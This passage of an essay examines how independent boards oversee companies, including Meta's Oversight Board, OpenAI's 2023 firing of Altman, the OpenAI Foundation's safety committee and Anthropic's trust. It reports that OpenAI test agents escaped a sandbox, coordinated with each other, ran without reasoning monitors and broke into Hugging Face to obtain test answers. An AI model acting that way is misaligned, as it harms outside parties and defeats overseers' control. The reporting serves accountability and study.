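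Some of the individual changes are easier to judge. After Meta agreed to allow an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader, posts containing it on Instagram rose by 29% across the same set of accounts. After it relaxed a rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. There was no comparison group of similar accounts under the old rules, so news events could explain part of either increase. Meta also now offers users a short lesson instead of a penalty for a first minor offence. In three months of 2025, nearly 3 million users started the lesson and more than 80% finished it.

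Meta made its largest recent change to content policy without consulting the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated the accuracy of posts, and rely on notes written by users instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily. Meta later asked the Board for advice on extending user-written notes to other countries (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

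The Oversight Board's position in 2026 is mixed. Meta had answered 326 of its recommendations by the end of 2025 and has, for the first time, let it review decisions to disable whole accounts. No other social media company has joined or copied the Board. The Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like", and Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* quotes it on "moments when hoped-for impact did not materialise". In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's treatment of the "No Kings" protest movement's Instagram account and about elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

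### Which powers went with influence

| Power | Ben & Jerry's independent board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rulings | On licensing and use of the trademark | On individual posts |
| Own budget | None; the owner paid the directors and funded the foundation | An irrevocable trust, which Meta refills |
| Access to information | The chief executive sat on the board | Some, but less than the Board wants |
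| Right to publish | Through the press; the owner ran the company's website | Yes, and Meta must reply to recommendations |

The Ben & Jerry's board had a more valuable veto than Meta's Oversight Board, but Unilever, its owner, found a way around it. The Oversight Board's separate budget seems to have mattered a good deal, because Meta can't cut off its funding during a dispute. During their first lawsuit, the Ben & Jerry's directors accused Unilever of withholding their pay and the company's charitable donations. In 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year.

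The right to publish and Meta's duty to reply probably explain much of the Board's influence over policies it cannot dictate. Refusing a recommendation causes Meta some embarrassment, which a company can often avoid easily by agreeing. Axon's board had no similar process, so its members' objection could have an effect only if they resigned. Access to information is harder to assess because every board had some, but Axon and Meta both left their boards out of the most important decisions.

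These comparisons are limited because the stakes differed as much as the boards' powers did. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing. Ending a licence in Israel exposed Unilever to lawsuits there and in the United States and to divestment by American states, and Unilever fought back. Companies may obey independent boards when doing so costs them little, whatever powers the boards have. Withholding a leading AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so Meta's good record of obeying rulings on single posts is weak evidence that an AI company would keep a similar promise about a release.

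## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of its chief executive in 2023

Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss their company's chief executive, and on Friday, 17 November 2023, they fired Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and most of those who had fired him were leaving the board.

Much of what the public knows about those five days comes from sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

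### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a business that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and the nonprofit would get everything above it. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps.

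Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain how the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business. The nonprofit owned a small company that was the general partner, or partner in charge, of the partnership in which investors and employees held their stakes. That company also managed a subsidiary in which Microsoft owned 49%. The board had this control even though tax filings suggest that the nonprofit's own interest in the subsidiary was no more than half.

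In the agreement for an affiliated company, investors accepted a warning that the duty to OpenAI's mission took precedence over profit and that there might never be any profit (Aestas, 2023). Another agreement advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their fiduciary duties to a charity and its purposes, and OpenAI's charter also declared a primary duty "to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner thought that such statements might have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty. The statements also left it unclear who could enforce that duty. Delaware's attorney general could enforce it, and perhaps California's could too, but Aprill and colleagues doubted whether anyone else could sue, apart from a current or former director.

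Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when the mission and investors' interests might conflict. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

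Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board, according to Fortune (2023). In return for its money and computing power, it could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as Bing. When Microsoft first invested, Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology and would refuse any licence that was contrary to the mission. The board kept that legal right, but it became harder to exercise as OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's computers.

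### What the directors knew

The outside directors knew little about the company they controlled. Toner testified that she learned about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

By her account, the events that led to the firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman's honesty. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Three of the five outsiders on the 2019 board had left by the autumn of 2023.

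The three independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent a 52-page memo to them alone, as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Altman denied at the trial that he had tried to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider.

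Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her information with the other executives it concerned because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". The information in one passage about Altman's previous job went from another executive to Murati, then to Sutskever, and then to the directors. The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever could not recall discussing this with the directors. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

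The claim most relevant to public safety concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever included the episode in his memo without asking the lawyer involved. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

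Even so, these directors were better informed than Boeing's, who never heard their engineers' warnings about the 737 MAX. Executives brought evidence of what they saw as misconduct, and the independent directors asked for it in writing but then seem to have done little to test it.

The directors who fired Altman may have felt short of time. In October, Toner had published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If someone loyal to Altman had replaced her, the board could have split three to three over firing him.

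### Five days in November

In a statement on Friday, 17 November, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive, and the directors expected "a seamless transition". They removed Brockman as chairman and said he would stay at the company, but he quit that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of the firing a minute before the public did.

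Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, but not which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board's willingness to consider handing the company to a competitor is less surprising given that OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety harder.

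Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting that happen could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed with her in that case, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

On Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from Sunday evening. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. When he asked how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

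By Monday, Nadella had publicly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the firing.

On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer on the board.

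### How the board lost

Nobody showed that the directors had exceeded their powers. They kept their formal authority throughout, but they had very little of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. They legally controlled the company's shares and contracts, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft owned the computers.

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were valuing OpenAI at $80 billion to $90 billion, and employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that the firing put at risk. Aprill and colleagues observed that the protest letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain from that valuation. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* argues more generally that AI startups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on large technology companies' resources, so a structure that restrains only stockholders does not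 account for employees with equity.

Money was probably not the whole explanation. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his equity, although The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts its recent value at about $7 billion. The staff had heard only one vague sentence about why Altman was fired, and many may have been loyal to him or afraid for their work.

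The directors' choice depended on how many employees would actually leave. As an invented example, suppose they valued OpenAI at 60 under Altman and at 100 under a new chief executive if all the staff stayed, with the second value falling in proportion to the number who left. Holding out would then have been the better choice if fewer than 40% of the 770 employees left, which is 308 people, or 44% of those who signed the letter. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so fewer than 308 might have left, but the directors could not find out without risking the company.

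Microsoft's offer made the threat more believable, because people who left could keep working together with plenty of computing power. It also worsened the board's position in a way that isn't included in the calculation. If most of the researchers had gone to Microsoft, they would have built the same technology at an ordinary company, with no charity in control. Toner's view that the mission might survive the company's destruction is easier to defend if the staff would have scattered or slowed down instead of moving together.

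Microsoft had no right to appoint directors to the charity's board, but it helped choose the new ones. AI News (2026) reports Nadella's testimony that he and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, and that another of the 14 later joined the board. Musk's lawyer also questioned Altman about making his return conditional on the old board's removal and on vetting the new one with Nadella.

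The directors made a serious mistake, and the people with the most money at stake corrected it within a week. The nonprofit structure was supposed to keep out their influence, so it's hard to call the correction accountability. The officials with legal authority over the charity played no visible part in those five days.

### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the work, and the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI released in March 2024 supports parts of both sides' accounts.

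WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement was accurate and that the board acted within its "broad discretion" when it fired Altman after losing trust in him. It also found that the directors acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, a warning to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee the upheaval. In WilmerHale's view, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

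That last finding does not mean the firing was wrong, though it has been easy to misread that way. A board may dismiss a chief executive for reasons that fall well short of requiring it, and most dismissals are of this kind.

The summary also says that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner had similarly said that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company. The firing could still be relevant to safety, because if Murati's account of the safety review is true, the board could not rely on what the chief executive said about the procedure meant to catch dangerous models. However, Murati was not a director, and the summary doesn't mention the episode.

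OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them some stake in the result. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

### Competing explanations

One view is that the directors were right about Altman but handled his removal badly. Several people who worked closely with him have testified to his dishonesty. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati found him deceptive at times, and a former director who voted to fire him described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Yet Murati also wanted him back. In *‘My concern with Sam was…’* (Financial Express), she says her complaints were about management and blames the board's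 process for "complete and utter chaos".

The directors clearly could have done better by interviewing the people the memo named, making sure Murati would support the decision before appointing her, and preparing an explanation for the staff. They had a reason for secrecy before the firing, since Sutskever expected Altman to stop them if he found out. That reason disappeared once Altman was gone, but Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done. The directors may have been protecting Murati or worried about a lawsuit, but they failed to persuade the staff largely because they didn't explain their decision.

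Another explanation is that these directors were unfit to make the decision. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters, and Nadella called the firing "amateur city". Fried and Reiter use the episode as one of their examples of guardians who harm both investors and the mission. The directors' failure to foresee the staff's reaction supports this explanation, since a director who knew the company well would probably have expected it. But the directors also complained of being kept uninformed, and if a chief executive withholds information from his directors, their ignorance is a weak argument for leaving him in charge.

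A board that had persuaded Murati to stand by the decision to fire Altman might have won, if she is right about her own influence. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She seems to have been the person who mattered most, and the directors had her evidence but not her support. Toner testified that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) relates. I think it goes too far to claim that any board would have lost, although Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge, and the consumer group Public Citizen described a fight between the nonprofit and the for-profit, "and the for-profit won".

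Finally, the firing may have worked against safety even if it was justified. The board lost three of the people most willing to challenge Altman, and future directors saw what to expect if they tried. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports Murati's testimony that he went on telling different people different things after his return. On the other hand, the new board set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added directors with much more experience of large organisations. The hotline directly addresses the old board's dependence on one executive's screenshots, provided that employees trust it. The effects of the firing should also be compared with what would have happened without it, and Toner might have lost her seat anyway.

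These explanations overlap, and the evidence that would separate them is mostly private.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, bad execution | Confirmation of the memo's main claims from people other than Murati | WilmerHale's full report and the accounts of the executives named in the memo |
| Directors unfit to decide | Proof that the main claims were false, or that the directors ignored contrary evidence | Board minutes and a record of whom the directors questioned |
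| Any board would have lost | Signs that staff would have left even after a full explanation | Employees' private intentions and Microsoft's internal plans |
| Harm to safety | Weaker safety decisions under the new board than under the old one | Records of release decisions before and after November 2023 |

The trial filled some of these gaps, but its witnesses had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Toner was defending her own decision, and Sutskever still owned a large stake in OpenAI. Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, chose much of the testimony the jury heard. WilmerHale's lawyers questioned people on both sides before any of this testimony was given, so their full report is probably the best single source. OpenAI could publish it with employees' names removed.

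## OpenAI's Foundation since the 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California strongly influenced the structure that followed the 2023 crisis. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control, leaving the nonprofit to run programmes in health care, education and science. After the attorneys general pushed back, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company, OpenAI Group. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a signed memorandum in California and a matching statement in Delaware.

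### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation appoints and removes the Group's directors through special shares called Class N. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that let holders vote for directors.

Class N is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. But shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, so selling would make the Foundation's directors easier to remove. If the Foundation votes the 26% it held in October 2025 against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares (66.7 ÷ 74) must be in favour, compared with two-thirds if it had sold everything. The Foundation would choose the replacements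 in either case.

The Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. This goes well beyond ordinary PBC law, because profit should not count in these decisions. However, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director could still sincerely believe that releasing a risky model early serves that mission, or that the revenue will pay for research that does.

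The rule also depends on what counts as a safety decision, which the Group's charter doesn't define, according to Fortune. Not For Private Gain regretted in its 2025 statement that the rule doesn't clearly cover matters such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

The Foundation's safety committee, the SSC, can demand safety measures or halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the Group is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters. OpenAI must send this contract to California's attorney general, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

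The 2025 restructuring ended the nonprofit's management of the whole business, its claim to all profits above the investors' caps, and its right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain therefore considers the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the old structure. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the new structure the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board had more legal power than the new one and still lost to Altman in 2023, so how the Foundation uses its powers probably matters more than the powers it gave up.

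Critics also noticed that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission in its 2024 tax filing. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, treats this as a significant shift. The change may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but the tax form isn't the governing document. The agreement ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution".

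### Who sits only on the Foundation's board

In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors (88%) also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish data, companies did best when a few of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, sat on both boards.

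The agreements required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board alone. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. The Foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee. He and Kolter can attend the Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

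California's memorandum had called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on that board, and OpenAI had said that an existing director would "transition" to this role. Bringing in a newcomer instead meant that nobody had to leave the Group's board. It also satisfied Delaware's wording, which requires only that two Foundation directors not sit on the Group's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical website that grades the company on its promises, calls this the bare minimum and suggests that the motive was public relations. Nine of the eleven directors (82%) still sit on both boards.

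Christiano's appointment probably improved the Foundation's competence more than its independence. He and Kolter can't outvote the other nine directors, but they understand the technology and should have more influence on the smaller SSC. Christiano also advises the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role, so his appointment has reduced the help he can give the government.

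Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and advocates from two AI policy groups, found that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez's and Vince's companies are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is another large customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund. Altman has stakes in several suppliers and partners.

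The Report Card adds that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look into that deal. The coalition has long wanted an independent charity to take over the nonprofit's assets, so no version of the present structure was likely to satisfy it.

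These ties create different incentives. A bank that uses OpenAI's models benefits if they are capable, but would suffer if they exposed its customers' data. Someone who owns part of a supplier gains whenever OpenAI builds more and faster, which is a more serious conflict for a director deciding whether to slow down.

The Foundation is one of the Group's largest investors. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake is worth roughly $190 billion, after new investment diluted it to perhaps 22%. If a delayed release lowered the Group's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, almost twice what it pledged in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Its directors can't keep the money, but those who want the Foundation to fund medical research have an unselfish reason to care about the share price.

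The Foundation will also receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. It could also reward caution, since an early disaster would probably prevent that rise. Which incentive is stronger depends on how likely the directors think a disaster is.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", that the committee's questions had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

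This partly answers Weissman's complaint, since the committee has at least slowed the business down. But Kolter did not say publicly which models were delayed, for how long or what worried the committee. The SSC had similar powers before October 2025, so the delays may have happened under the old structure. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays of a few days that mattered little to the business.

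A dispute in February 2026 shows why the SSC's power to go beyond OpenAI's own rules is useful. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined a high hacking risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. A company that interprets its own rules will usually conclude that it complied, but the SSC can demand safeguards however the framework is interpreted. Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC considered doing so.

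### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in involved about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets and, according to Not For Private Gain, also copied private code and took internal credentials.

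Not For Private Gain's timeline, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own reports, suggests that the company could have prevented the attack. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages. In late June staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server in early July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. It ran the tests without switching on the monitors that check models' reasoning. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

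OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but it hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs, which matters for judging the structure. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its members made a poor decision despite having the independence they needed. If it didn't know, the failure resembles Boeing's, where engineers' worries never reached the directors.

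The second possibility is easy to believe, because the clause guaranteeing Kolter information covers only what the company regularly sends the Group's directors and anything else on safety that it shares with them. If executives don't tell the Group's board about an incident, the clause doesn't entitle him to hear about it. The Foundation can ask for access to the Group's staff and research under another clause, but someone has to know what to ask for.

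The incident also happened during testing, before there was a release for the SSC to halt. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have insisted that OpenAI monitor every test of a model's hacking ability. But a committee that mainly reviews finished models would address the problem too late. As more of the danger arises inside the company, a veto over releases protects against less of it.

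In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. Not For Private Gain accepts that models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

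In August OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, an unreleased model, until that work met stricter security standards. The pause must have been a sacrifice for the company, and critics give it credit for this, but they object that OpenAI was writing the standards during an emergency. OpenAI had left the safeguards for the most dangerous models to a later update of its Preparedness Framework, which it had not revised since April 2025. The framework also doesn't mention the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI has promised a new version. It is not public whether the committee or the executives decided on the pause.

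### Staff, money and the missing report

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the hires as people to run grants in health, AI resilience and civil society, a chief financial officer and a director of operations. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director then and had not found one by September.

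Taylor seems to think this is the right division of work. Asked at the trial whether the Foundation had staff doing AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A charity has little reason to duplicate the Group's laboratories, but it does need staff to supervise the Group. If it leaves safety to the people it oversees, it is again relying on what executives choose to report.

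Lack of money or legal rights can't explain the gap. Under the California agreement, the Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The Foundation could also hire its own specialists. Twenty of them at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion the Foundation plans to give away. The nonprofit gave out $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It is growing quickly from a small base and may yet build a supervisory staff.

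The Group also agreed to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and none seems to have appeared since. The review asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the SSC had used its powers, how the committee learned about incidents, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Those answers would make it much easier to judge the committee than Kolter's few sentences do.

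### Outside assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised something similar, Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
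| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

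These tasks relate more closely to what went wrong in July than a pre-release check would. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give six people four months inside OpenAI and require two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

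Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

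The restriction on employees is the most worrying. At Boeing and in OpenAI's own 2023 crisis, the important information came from people inside the company, and some of them would not have wanted to speak with their employer present. The right to publish unfavourable findings is a strength.

OpenAI still chose all four assessors and can decline to renew them. The Foundation could fix this by choosing and paying the assessors and having them report directly to the SSC, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat's experiment. That would also give the committee technical staff it doesn't seem to have.

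### Who can enforce the terms

Elon Musk asked a court to reverse the 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion. He had sued in 2024 and said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but on 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

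Musk promised to appeal, but it is not clear whether he has. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports an appeal by his company xAI, but in a separate case about trade secrets. For now the 2025 structure stands, though the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI is keeping to the terms.

The two attorneys general are the main outsiders who can enforce those terms. Delaware's represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". The Foundation's directors must meet California's office twice a year if it asks, and the Group's senior staff must do so four times a year. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalties. The terms apply only to the parties, so groups such as Not For Private Gain can complain to the attorneys general but can't sue over a broken promise themselves. Current or former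 directors of the nonprofit and large shareholders of the Group might be able to sue over the directors' duties.

The Foundation could act faster than any of these people because it can dismiss the Group's directors without going to court. But nine of the eleven people who would make that decision also sit on the Group's board.

California sued both the Foundation and the Group on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth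 ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The reported claims rest on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any company in the state. Bonta doesn't appear to have accused the directors of breaking the 2025 agreement or their duties to the charity, perhaps because a misleading public statement is easier to prove than what directors had in mind when they made a safety decision. California has so far relied on powers it would have had even if OpenAI had not kept its nonprofit.

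The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, although courts can count violations in ways that make the total far larger. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of money meant for the public, which Bonta is trying to protect. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes in how it tests models. Such an order would matter most, since it would bind the executives whatever the Foundation's directors decided.

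## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Nine of the eleven people who choose OpenAI Group's directors also sit on its board. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors do not sit on its board, work for the company or own its shares. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish data, companies did badly both when the people choosing the directors overlapped completely with the board and when they did not overlap at all. Anthropic's trustees never have to judge their own work, but they have to find out from outside the company what its executives are doing.

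### How the trust works

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* credits Dario Amodei with writing most of OpenAI's charter. The founders wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for their first fundraising in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic and its lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the design. The trust replaced the committee that year, and the company created a new class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone.

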